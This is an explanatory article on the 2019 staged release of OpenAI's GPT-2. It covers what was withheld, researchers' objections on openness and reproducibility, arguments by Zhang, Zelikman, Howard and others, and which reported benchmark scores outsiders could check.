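# Machine learning researchers' objections to the withholding of GPT-2 on grounds of openness and reproducibility

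## What OpenAI held back in 2019 and what researchers were used to sharing

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts text and can therefore write it. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and published a paper about it along with the smallest of its four versions. The company withheld the three larger versions and the code and text used to train them, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. It released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months. Many machine learning researchers objected. Some complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check the results, others that the policy favoured laboratories rich enough to build such a model themselves, and many saw a break with their field's habit of publishing openly. How strong these objections are depends partly on exactly what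 OpenAI withheld and how open the field had been before.

### The model and its weights

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied GPT-2, write the probability of a passage x, made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

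Each factor is the probability of one symbol given all the symbols before it. In GPT-2, the symbols are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. A program that can estimate these factors can also generate text by repeatedly drawing a likely next symbol and adding it to the passage.

GPT-2 makes its estimates with a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and the full model has about 1.5 billion of them. During training, the network predicts the next symbol in a real passage, and the training code compares the prediction with the actual symbol. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right symbol more probable. After many repetitions, the weights contain whatever the model has learned of grammar, fact and style. Anyone who has them, together with a short program that defines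 the network, can run the model, examine its parts, or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review with a given star rating and product category.

Radford and colleagues built GPT-2 by scaling up GPT, OpenAI's model of the year before, with only a few changes to its architecture. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of GPT and was trained on more than ten times as much text. At that size, it could attempt tasks for which it had not been specifically trained, such as answering questions about a passage or translating a sentence. It also set records on seven of the eight language-modelling tests that Radford and colleagues tried, with no training on the tests' own data. On LAMBADA, where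 the task is to predict the last word of a passage using a long stretch of the text before it, accuracy rose from 59 to 63 per cent.

GPT-2's lead was narrow on WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, where it reached a perplexity of 17.5 against an earlier best of 18.3 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better). On the eighth test it did far worse than earlier models, and it fell well short of specialised systems in translation and summarisation.

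The quality of GPT-2's writing struck people. Given two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued with a news story that included a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI said openly that it had picked its published samples by hand. It estimated that about half of the attempts gave a reasonable result on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, concludes that the quality of the generated text was novel even though the underlying methods were not. That also seems a fair summary of the test scores, and it explains why researchers could read the same paper and disagree about whether it described anything unusual.

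### What came out, and when

The table lists each item, its status on the day of the announcement, and its later history. OpenAI published the models gradually, from smallest to largest, and called this a staged release.

| Item | 14 February 2019 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Public | – |
| Sampling code, which runs a trained model | Public | – |
| Smallest model, 124 million parameters | Public | – |
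| Medium model, 355 million | Withheld | Public in May 2019 |
| Large model, 774 million | Withheld | Public in August 2019 |
| Full model, about 1.5 billion | Withheld | Public on 5 November 2019 |
| Training code | Withheld | Absent from every later release announcement |
| WebText, the training data | Withheld | Never released, apart from a sample |

Older writing on GPT-2 gives different sizes for the models. The paper listed the three smaller ones at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In a note beside its published code, OpenAI later said these counts "were wrong due to an error" and corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million. The count for the full model also rose, from 1,542 to 1,558 million, though the models themselves did not change.

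OpenAI was also cautious about the size of the models it released first. Until August 2019, it released nothing larger than what anyone could already download, although the new models were trained on better data. Radford and colleagues describe the smallest GPT-2 as equivalent to the original GPT, and the next one up as equivalent to the largest version of BERT, a 2018 Google model. Both the original GPT and BERT were already public. The small model released in February performed considerably worse than the full one, with a perplexity of 37.5 on WikiText-103, more than twice the full model's.

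OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 "responsibly" and label what they made with it. Shevlane doubts that the request was enforceable and knows of no attempt to enforce it. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models privately with selected partners. It completed the series of releases on 5 November with *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the same day.

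Many accounts of the episode end there, with everything apparently out. Two of the withheld items were not.

One of the things OpenAI held back was WebText, the dataset it used to train GPT-2. To build it, Radford and colleagues collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points ("karma") from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. They began with 45 million links, extracted the text, removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, and ended with slightly more than 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes. OpenAI described this method from the first day in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct the dataset. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, the documentation of a later dataset of the same kind, mentions one such independent reconstruction, called OpenWebTextCorpus. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*,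 the page from which most people now download the small model, confirms that OpenAI never published WebText itself and points readers to a list of its 1,000 most common web domains instead.

In May 2019 OpenAI published 250,000 WebText documents, equal to about 3 per cent of the dataset by number. It released them with a large collection of GPT-2's output to help researchers study the model's writing or learn to detect it. The documents came from the test set, which OpenAI had kept out of training to measure the models on unfamiliar text. Researchers could use them to compare human and machine writing, but not to find out what GPT-2 had been trained on.

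The evidence is less direct for the other item, the training code. OpenAI announced in February that it would not release this code. In May it released the medium model and the datasets, and in August the large model and a template legal agreement for sharing. In November it published more code, but this was for detecting text that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI did not mention the training code in any of these later announcements, and Hugging Face notes that the company disclosed neither how long the training took nor its exact details. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI never released the code, though it does not seem to have said so explicitly.

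Shevlane describes the February repository as holding "some of the code necessary for training GPT-2". This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because running a network and training it both require the code that defines its structure, and the sampling code included that part. Outsiders lacked the program that feeds in the data, measures the error and adjusts the weights, along with all the settings that OpenAI had used.

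### The field's habits before GPT-2

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and by 2018 the papers were free to read. Boing Boing's *Thousands of prominent AI researchers tell Nature they won't have anything to* (2018) reproduces a statement that NIPS, ICML, ICLR and nearly all the other main outlets charged neither readers nor authors. Many authors also posted their papers online before a conference had accepted them. Once a paper was out, its authors could not control who used the ideas and could ask only for a citation.

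Shevlane, who interviewed 37 people in and around the field between 2019 and 2021, describes a looser custom of sharing what the research had produced alongside the papers. Researchers put their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and linked to it from the paper, which reviewers liked to see. When training cost too much for others to repeat, colleagues generally expected the weights too. Most work used public datasets, and people who built a new one were supposed to share it.

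Researchers had scientific reasons for sharing code and models. Shevlane compares code to a biologist's lab notebook, because it lets others repeat the experiment, and argues that "the best description of the model is the model itself". With the weights, a sceptic can test whether a model performs as its makers report.

The custom had exceptions, however. Google and Facebook researchers published work that used in-house datasets the companies did not share, such as Google's JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which Shevlane quotes, credits the field with "a high degree of openness" but describes "many" papers, not all, as coming with source code. By these standards, withholding WebText was not unusual for a large company. Withholding the weights was more unusual, and the stated reason was unprecedented. Shevlane knows of no attempt before 2019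 to change how AI researchers share their work because of risks to society.

The recent examples in GPT-2's line of research all pointed towards release. In 2018 the Allen Institute for AI published the weights of ELMo, a model that represents each word based on the sentence around it. The same year, OpenAI released the original GPT and Google released BERT. Other groups could download any of these models and fine-tune it for their own task without paying for the first and most expensive round of training, and much research soon relied on them. A researcher who read the GPT-2 paper in February 2019 had good reason to expect a download link for the full model. The precedent was imperfect, though, because BERT was clearly weaker than GPT-2 at generating long, coherent text, the ability that worried OpenAI.

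A dispute the year before gives some idea of how strongly researchers felt about openness. Springer Nature had announced a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge its readers. On 30 April 2018 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, published a statement whose signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported more than two thousand signatures almost at once. *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion* (Hutson, 2018) reported about 3,000 by 15 May, mostly from academic computer scientists. Gizmodo Australia reported well over 3,000, including people from Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford and Google.

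Information Today Europe's *AI researchers call for boycott of paywalled journal* reports that the signatories recalled in their statement how the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* had resigned together in 2001 to found a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They also objected to journals that are free to read but charge the author. According to Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, Dietterich's stated aim was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with little money. Researchers raised much the same concern in 2019 when they asked who could afford to rebuild GPT-2.

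The boycott is a limited measure of how researchers felt about GPT-2, though. Three thousand people signed the pledge in about two weeks, but it covered only papers, not code, weights or data. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper was free to read from the first day and would have satisfied every signatory. The critics of 2019 were extending the field's firmly settled principle of open papers to code, weights and data, which researchers shared only out of habit.

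### OpenAI's founding statement and its Charter

OpenAI's name and its early statements gave people particular reason to expect openness from it. When it started as a non-profit in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This commitment was weaker than many people remember, because it did not require publication and did not mention weights or datasets. The founders' remarks at the time went further. Sam Altman, one of the two chairs, told an interviewer that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, was more guarded and said within weeks that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, though it would do so by default.

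OpenAI gradually added the qualification to its official statements. On an undated page from when it had 60 research staff, it promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private where there were safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its operating principles, OpenAI said that it currently published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would instead share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public.

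A researcher who felt misled in February 2019 could therefore point to the founding statement, and OpenAI could point to the ten months' notice it had given in the Charter. The Charter has been the better guide to the company's later conduct. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) sets out five commitments for OpenAI. None of them is to publish research, even though Altman also calls the old nervousness about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry". In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing and presented GPT-2 as perhaps the first case of it, but said it was not sure the decision was right.

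## The open letter to OpenAI and the case for withholding

OpenAI based its case for withholding the full model partly on its doubt about that decision. The company held that nobody could yet tell whether people would do more good or more harm with the model, and that wrongly releasing it, unlike wrongly withholding it, would be permanent. It did not claim to know that the model was dangerous.

### OpenAI's argument from uncertainty

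The good uses OpenAI expected were writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition. The bad ones were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI did not estimate how likely or how large any of these were. When asked in a panel discussion soon afterwards, two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, were not highly confident that the good uses would outnumber the bad, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*.

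Uncertainty alone favours neither choice, but OpenAI decided against full release because it could not be undone. Vincent's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports that Brundage called full release an "irreversible" move. A model's owner can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall weights that people have copied. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, compared GPT-2 with the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes. Their developers had released them as open source, and people around the world soon used them to make pornography of others without consent. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, offered social media as another warning. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) quotes him as saying that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that they might be changing how a democracy talks and informs itself.

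OpenAI also argued that withholding the weights would give AI researchers more time to discuss what such systems might do. It acknowledged that other groups could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result, but believed that fewer organisations would be able to do this at first if it withheld the weights. It promised to discuss the strategy in public again after six months, but did not say when it would release the full model or what would have to happen first.

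This is a sensible way to reason about a step that nobody can undo, but waiting is worthwhile only if what people learn in the meantime outweighs what researchers lose by going without the model. The benefit also shrinks sharply when someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI could hold back only its own copy of one model because, as it admitted, the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

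The wait produced some knowledge. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report OpenAI published in August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes staged release as a way to leave time between models for studying risks and benefits. By then, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University had tested how believable the model's writing was. Readers on average took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

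OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, but others had replicated it after about six. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the August report, notes that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, though some of them also chose to release theirs in stages. MIT Technology Review spoke to Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had already produced an open-source version.

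In the company's defence, Brundage also told Vincent that OpenAI had meant to warn about a broader class of increasingly capable text generators as well as about GPT-2, and should have been more precise about the difference. If the decision was partly a rehearsal for later models, it could have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless. But evidence that GPT-2 was harmless still makes withholding it harder to justify, since researchers went without the model whether or not it was dangerous. Clark, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he drew a comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly.

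### Hugh Zhang's plea for release

The nearest thing to an open letter was Hugh Zhang's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient. Zhang was an editor at the magazine and a researcher in Stanford University's natural language processing group. The magazine's later reply to the essay cites it as "Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model", which was evidently the original title.

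Zhang wrote the essay alone and collected no signatures. Nobody else seems to have organised a signed letter about GPT-2 either, although thousands of researchers had signed the journal boycott less than a year before. Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher who had just joined Google DeepMind, surveyed the dispute in his newsletter the following month. *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* named eight experts who had taken a position in their own posts, and mentioned no joint statement. The eight disagreed a good deal, so a common text would have been hard to write.

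Zhang argued that withholding GPT-2 did little for safety and would harm research. The safety claim depends on a distinction between destructive and deceptive technologies. Destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, engineered viruses and the atom bomb, act on the physical world. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, so society has to restrict both the materials and the instructions. Even then, Zhang adds, a discoverer's silence is not enough, because another group will make the same discovery within years or even months unless some outside force stops the research.

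Zhang classes GPT-2 with deepfakes, Photoshop, the printing press and the internet as a deceptive technology, meaning one that acts on people's beliefs. In Zhang's view, such a tool loses most of its power once the public knows what people can do with it, so the best defence is to make its abilities as widely known as possible.

Zhang drew evidence from the history of edited photographs. Stalin had official pictures altered to remove rivals who had been executed, and propagandists changed the words on protesters' signs, at a time when few people knew that photographs could be doctored. When Photoshop appeared, many feared that open access to photo editing would lead to widespread abuse. Thirty years later, high-school students could use it, and Zhang thought society had come through "relatively unscathed" because everybody knew about Photoshop. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of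 generated text in the same way.

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's unicorn story, the animals have a distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. The prompt presents them as a new discovery, yet the model soon writes of a mystery almost two centuries old. Zhang suspected that the choice of prompt hid deeper faults, because nonsense does not stand out in a story about talking unicorns. Zhang concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse.

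Zhang corrected this part after Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, pointed out that it linked to the wrong page of sample outputs. Zhang added a note saying that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories", and changed the article accordingly. The revised text still says that GPT-2 was a long way from human coherence. The correction weakens Zhang's case that the model was too poor to misuse, but the argument from awareness doesn't depend on the model being poor. If public knowledge makes deceptive tools harmless, it should do so for capable ones as well as poor ones.

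Zhang saw three benefits of open source for research. It lets researchers build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it, and Zhang feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's new policy. It also makes people outside the field aware of a technology. Few of them read OpenAI's blog, but many had seen the invented faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com or heard about the computer-generated portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars, both made with open-source programs. Finally, it lets others check the work. Zhang granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, given its reputation, but thought that less honest groups would take advantage if researchers stopped asking for proof.

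Zhang also offered a compromise. For a particularly dangerous deceptive tool, a short delay between publishing the paper and releasing the code might be wise, so that the public could absorb the news before someone moved quickly to abuse the tool. If OpenAI believed that GPT-2 was such a tool, Zhang argued, it should commit to a release date in the near future.

This brought Zhang closer to OpenAI's position than the essay's title suggests. Both accepted that people might need time to prepare, but they disagreed over whether the wait should have a fixed end. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objected to the lack of a date, arguing that "responsible disclosure", a term OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, always ends in publication. OpenAI never committed to a date in advance. In May it explained that it was weighing factors including how easily people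 could get coherent text from each size of model, what signs of misuse it could find, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. A fixed date would have spared researchers an open-ended wait, but it would also have obliged OpenAI to release the model even if its monitoring had turned up serious abuse.

### Whether awareness protects readers

Zhang's safety argument depends on the public knowing what GPT-2 can do, which people can learn without having the weights. OpenAI had said in February that people would need to become more sceptical of what they read online, and newspapers spread the warning widely. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that in the spring Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try the smaller models OpenAI had released. Photoshop is an awkward example for an advocate of open source, since Adobe sold it as a closed commercial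 program. People learned about photo editing by using the program and seeing the results, without needing its source code.

The comparison between text and photographs is also weaker than it looks. Photographs used to count as evidence that something had happened, and people lost some of that trust when they learned how easy photographs were to edit. Readers have always known, however, that a written statement may be false, so learning that a machine can write false statements gives them little extra protection.

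GPT-2 threatened to increase the quantity of disinformation. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and a former intern at OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that disinformation campaigns work because people are heavily influenced by how many others around them seem to share a view, even when the view makes no sense. A reader may know that programs write some of the comments under an article and still not know how many real people agree with them. Lowe also expected short generated texts to be harder to detect than fake video, because a video contains far more detail in which a program can leave traces.

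The Cornell result suggests that readers could not have protected themselves by looking more closely. If people believe invented articles nearly as often as real ones, they can learn almost nothing from how an article looks, and can avoid the false ones only by trusting all articles less, including the true ones. Losing trust in writing would leave them with much less to rely on than losing trust in photographs, which written testimony can replace. The result does not show, however, that the invented articles changed anyone's opinions, which a propagandist needs to do. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, an account of a study of GPT-2, treats passing as authentic and persuading people as separate matters. In *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain worried that the sheer volume of text GPT-2 could produce would add greatly to the noise in public debate, and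 were glad that OpenAI had delayed the full model while it monitored how people used the others.

Some harms do not depend on deceiving anyone. Deepfake pornography, the example OpenAI had used, injures the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. A flood of abusive messages would hurt its target whether a person or a program had written them. Zhang classes deepfakes and generated text as deceptive technologies, which awareness should counter, but awareness does little to prevent these harms.

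The historical evidence is also thin. It covers only one technology, photo retouching, and Zhang surely overstates its effect in claiming that it allowed Stalin to imprison and execute millions without losing power. It is still plausible that people become warier of a forgery once they have seen it done, but this supports public demonstrations and wide access to some version of the model better than it supports publishing the full weights.

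### Eric Zelikman's answer

The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who had consistently leaned towards releasing models before this case. Zhang gave feedback on the draft.

Zelikman's main worry was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. People had done this to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, when it was deciding whether to drop net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The fake comments in favour of dropping it were easy to spot because they were nearly identical, and hiring people to write different ones would have been slow and expensive. With GPT-2, a campaign could generate endless varied short comments on any side of any issue at almost no cost. This avoids Zhang's complaint about incoherence, because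 a two-sentence comment gives a model little room to contradict itself. Zelikman thought fake news did not need much coherence either, since it only had to roughly repeat the headline.

Zelikman also answered those who thought GPT-2 was too small an advance to argue about. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on LAMBADA, the last-word test, from 99 to 8.6. People score about 1 or 2. Zelikman accepted the common criticism that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, but thought it valuable to learn how far these could take a familiar method. The scores show a large gain in following a long passage, but are less informative about astroturfing, which needs only short texts.

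In the best part of the essay, Zelikman replied to the Photoshop example by agreeing that people could adapt to generated text but asking what they would have to give up. Websites could verify that every user is a real person, but at the time only about 0.1 per cent of Twitter's users had verified accounts, and verifying everyone would end much of the internet's anonymity. If sites verified people but let them post anonymously, users would be tempted to sell their accounts. People could listen only to those they trust, but that would reinforce existing echo chambers. It would also fail in a large forum, because trusting a friend does not mean trusting everyone the friend trusts. Or people could write longer and more complicated posts than a model could manage, but few want to write an essay whenever they comment on something, and better models would soon catch up.

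All these costs, however, come from the existence of the technology, which OpenAI could not prevent. Zelikman expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within a few months, and recognised that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from fake support could pay for their own. If so, websites would have to adapt anyway, and withholding GPT-2 would only postpone the expense. Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use the delay, and called for international agreements on how companies and governments may use such models and clear rules about who is accountable when a company causes harm with one. OpenAI did testify in Congress about synthetic media, including text, before its August report. That is some sign of lawmakers' attention, but a few months is very little time to pass a national law, let alone reach an international agreement.

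Zelikman partly conceded this, writing that a fixed delay would have been acceptable if the law and AI researchers could be expected to deal with the issue within a certain period. Zelikman saw no such period and thought a promise to publish once better laws existed would sound like a threat, so a plain refusal made the stronger appeal. Zelikman also valued GPT-2 as practice on a case with modest stakes, and suggested that institutional review boards, which protect the human subjects of research, might take on some responsibility for misuse. These are reasons to have the debate, but they would apply almost as well to a harmless model.

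The prediction about astroturfing is difficult to check. MIT Technology Review reported that by August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. But OpenAI had not yet released its full model, and any machine-written comments that observers mistook for human ones would not have been counted.

The two essayists held similar positions in practice. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the full model with some non-profit institutions, under contract and for defined research projects, and agreed with Zhang that people must understand a technology to counter it. They disagreed mainly about how valuable a few months of delay would be.

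### Jeremy Howard's two bad outcomes

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI had trained the original GPT for a month on eight GPUs. Howard scaled this up tenfold to match GPT-2's size, assuming that improvements in method would cancel out any extra passes through the data, and arrived at 80 GPUs for a month. A rented server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers came to roughly $50,000. Doubling this for trial and error gave about $100,000. A more patient group could buy eight GPUs and a machine to hold them for around $20,000 and train for ten months.

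Based on these figures, Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone replicated GPT-2, and he welcomed the extra time. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw normally helps others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a zero-day, and Howard did not want AI researchers to start to see zero-days as acceptable.

The policy might stop a small organisation that did not have $100,000, but it would not stop a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, which Howard thought the most likely misuse. He argued that the only practical defence was for many people to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation, much as volunteers build Wikipedia. Without access, they would have neither the defences nor a real understanding of what the model could and could not do. Ruder made the same objection,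 and Cohen later argued that withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

Howard concluded, "Frankly, I don't know." Releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner, and withholding it would leave people less able to respond. Within a week Howard was more favourable, telling Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing here", even if it had communicated the decision poorly. The comparison with computer security only partly supports that view. A software company can fix a flaw during the delay, which makes publication safe. As EFF objected, nobody could fix society's exposure to convincing fake text in that way, so there was no obvious point at which to stop withholding the model.

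### Other critics and sympathisers

Some researchers were angrier. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Others supported the decision. Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University told Axios it was "amazingly responsible".

Several people on Ruder's list fit neither camp. Robert Munro, a specialist in language technology and disaster response who now publishes as Robert Monarch, left readers to decide whether OpenAI was right. In *Should I Open-Source My Model?*, Monarch (2019) faulted the company for working only in English and for not testing whether software could recognise GPT-2's output, which would have taken a couple of days. But he also praised OpenAI for making an informed decision instead of following the custom of full release. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute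 for AI, cited GPT-2 when warning of an age of cheap forgery in an article excerpted as HSToday's *How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?*. By August he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

Sam Bowman of New York University gave OpenAI feedback on drafts of its announcement, then criticised the decision in the press. Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, criticised it on the blog Approximately Correct, in a post that Zeus News reproduces. The table lists what each of these people, and the EFF, objected to or approved of, and what they wanted done.

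| Who | Ground | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anima Anandkumar, Caltech and Nvidia | Academics lose access, while well-funded abusers can rebuild the model | Too early to withhold any research | Vincent; Axios |
| Zachary Lipton | GPT-2 is ordinary progress, so withholding it achieves nothing | A serious public discussion of actual threats | Zeus News |
| Sam Bowman | Research slows with no lasting gain in safety | None stated | Axios |
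| Delip Rao, expert in text generation | Fake news and spam rarely depend on well-written text | Better evidence of danger | Vincent |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | No rigorous assessment of the risks | Full access for academics and wider consultation | EFF |
| Robert Munro (mixed) | OpenAI was right to weigh the decision but did not test detection | Test for harms and look for remedies before deciding | Monarch |
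| Oren Etzioni (mixed) | Forgery is a real threat, but the fanfare was doubtful | Action against forgery; no call for release | HSToday; MIT Technology Review |
| Jeremy Howard (mixed, then favourable) | Delay gives warning but weakens defences | None; undecided at first | Howard; Axios |
| Ryan Lowe (sympathetic) | Automation could greatly enlarge disinformation campaigns | A workshop on publication norms and a safety checklist | Lowe |

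## Reproducibility: what outsiders could check without the full model

Several critics wanted the full model so they could check what OpenAI had reported about it. A week after the announcement, VentureBeat wrote that researchers elsewhere could not "fully verify or replicate" the results. Outsiders could still check some of the results, and how many depended on the kind of check.

### Four kinds of checking

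People use "reproducibility" for at least four activities. One is inspecting a model, where a researcher runs it on their own inputs, or looks at how the numbers inside it respond, to find out what it can do and why. This requires the weights and the code that defines the network. Another is verifying a reported score by giving the same trained model the same test and comparing the results. This requires the weights, the test and the exact scoring procedure.

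Reproduction and replication begin at an earlier stage, with the training. In a reproduction, another team repeats the experiment with the original model, code and data and gets the reported result. In a replication, the other team rebuilds the model with its own code and data and gets the same result. The ACM, an association of computer scientists, defines the terms roughly this way. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote the ACM's definitions but warn that researchers have used the two words in contradictory ways. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, for example, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) call a result replicable if it holds on new data and robust if it holds with new code.

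The table applies the four activities to the full version of GPT-2.

| Activity | What it takes | Before November 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Weights and the code that defines the network | Only OpenAI and, from May, its partners | Anyone |
| Verifying a score | Weights, test texts and scoring procedure | Only OpenAI and, from May, its partners | Anyone who can work out the procedure |
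| Reproduction | Training code and settings, WebText, computing power | Only OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Replication | The published description, new code and data, computing power | Anyone who could pay for it | Anyone who can pay for it |

GPT-2 has never been reproducible in the strict sense, because outsiders still lack WebText and the training code. For nine months, the staged release mainly kept them from inspecting the full model and verifying its scores.

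### Perplexity and the reported scores

Most of GPT-2's headline results are perplexities. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | preceding words))

where the sum runs over all N words. Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and gives the words that actually occur in it probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The natural logarithms of these numbers add up to −5.99. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.498, and exp(1.498) is about 4.47. On average, the model was about as unsure as a person choosing between four or five equally likely words. One bad guess costs a lot: if the model had given the third word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would have been about 14.1.

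To calculate a model's perplexity, researchers need the probability it gives to each word of a text somebody else wrote. They can't get these probabilities by reading the model's output, so they need either the weights or an owner who will supply the numbers.

Perplexity also depends on the choice of N. GPT-2 splits many words into pieces. Radford and colleagues added up the logarithms for all the pieces but divided by the number of words, or of whatever unit earlier researchers had used for that test. If the four words above had made five pieces and someone had divided by five, the perplexity would have been 3.31, even with the same model.

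Radford and colleagues reported scores for all four sizes of GPT-2. In the table below, higher is better for the percentages and lower is better for everything else. (Bits per character and bits per byte measure much the same thing as perplexity, on a different scale.)

| Test | Best earlier model | Small | Medium | Large | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.1 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
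| LAMBADA, per cent correct | 59.2 | 46.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns, per cent correct | 85.7 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| Children's Book Test, names, per cent correct | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.1 | 29.4 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| text8, bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.5 | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
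| enwik8, bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 |

### What the small model could confirm

The small model, the only one public in February, beat the best earlier model on three of the eight tests: WikiText-2, LAMBADA (by perplexity, though not by accuracy) and the Children's Book Test, in which a model picks the missing word in a story from ten candidates. Sceptics could not check the full model's perplexity of 8.6 on LAMBADA, but they could confirm that a much smaller model built in the same way scored about 35, when the old record was 99.8. That would have been good evidence that OpenAI's method worked.

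The later releases let outsiders check more of the records. The medium model also beat the earlier best on text8, and in August the large model did so on Penn Treebank and enwik8. Of the seven records OpenAI had announced, only the one on WikiText-103 depended on the full model, so by August outsiders could have confirmed that the other six had been broken, though not by how much.

The small model was less useful for testing Radford and colleagues' claim that a language model gets steadily better at many tasks as it gains parameters, because a single model supplies only one data point. The small model also barely had some of the abilities in question. On a set of factual questions, the full model answered 4.1 per cent correctly, while the small model scored no higher than the 1 per cent achieved by a trivial program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Someone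 who tested the small model would have found almost no ability to answer questions, and could not have told from this whether the full model had any.

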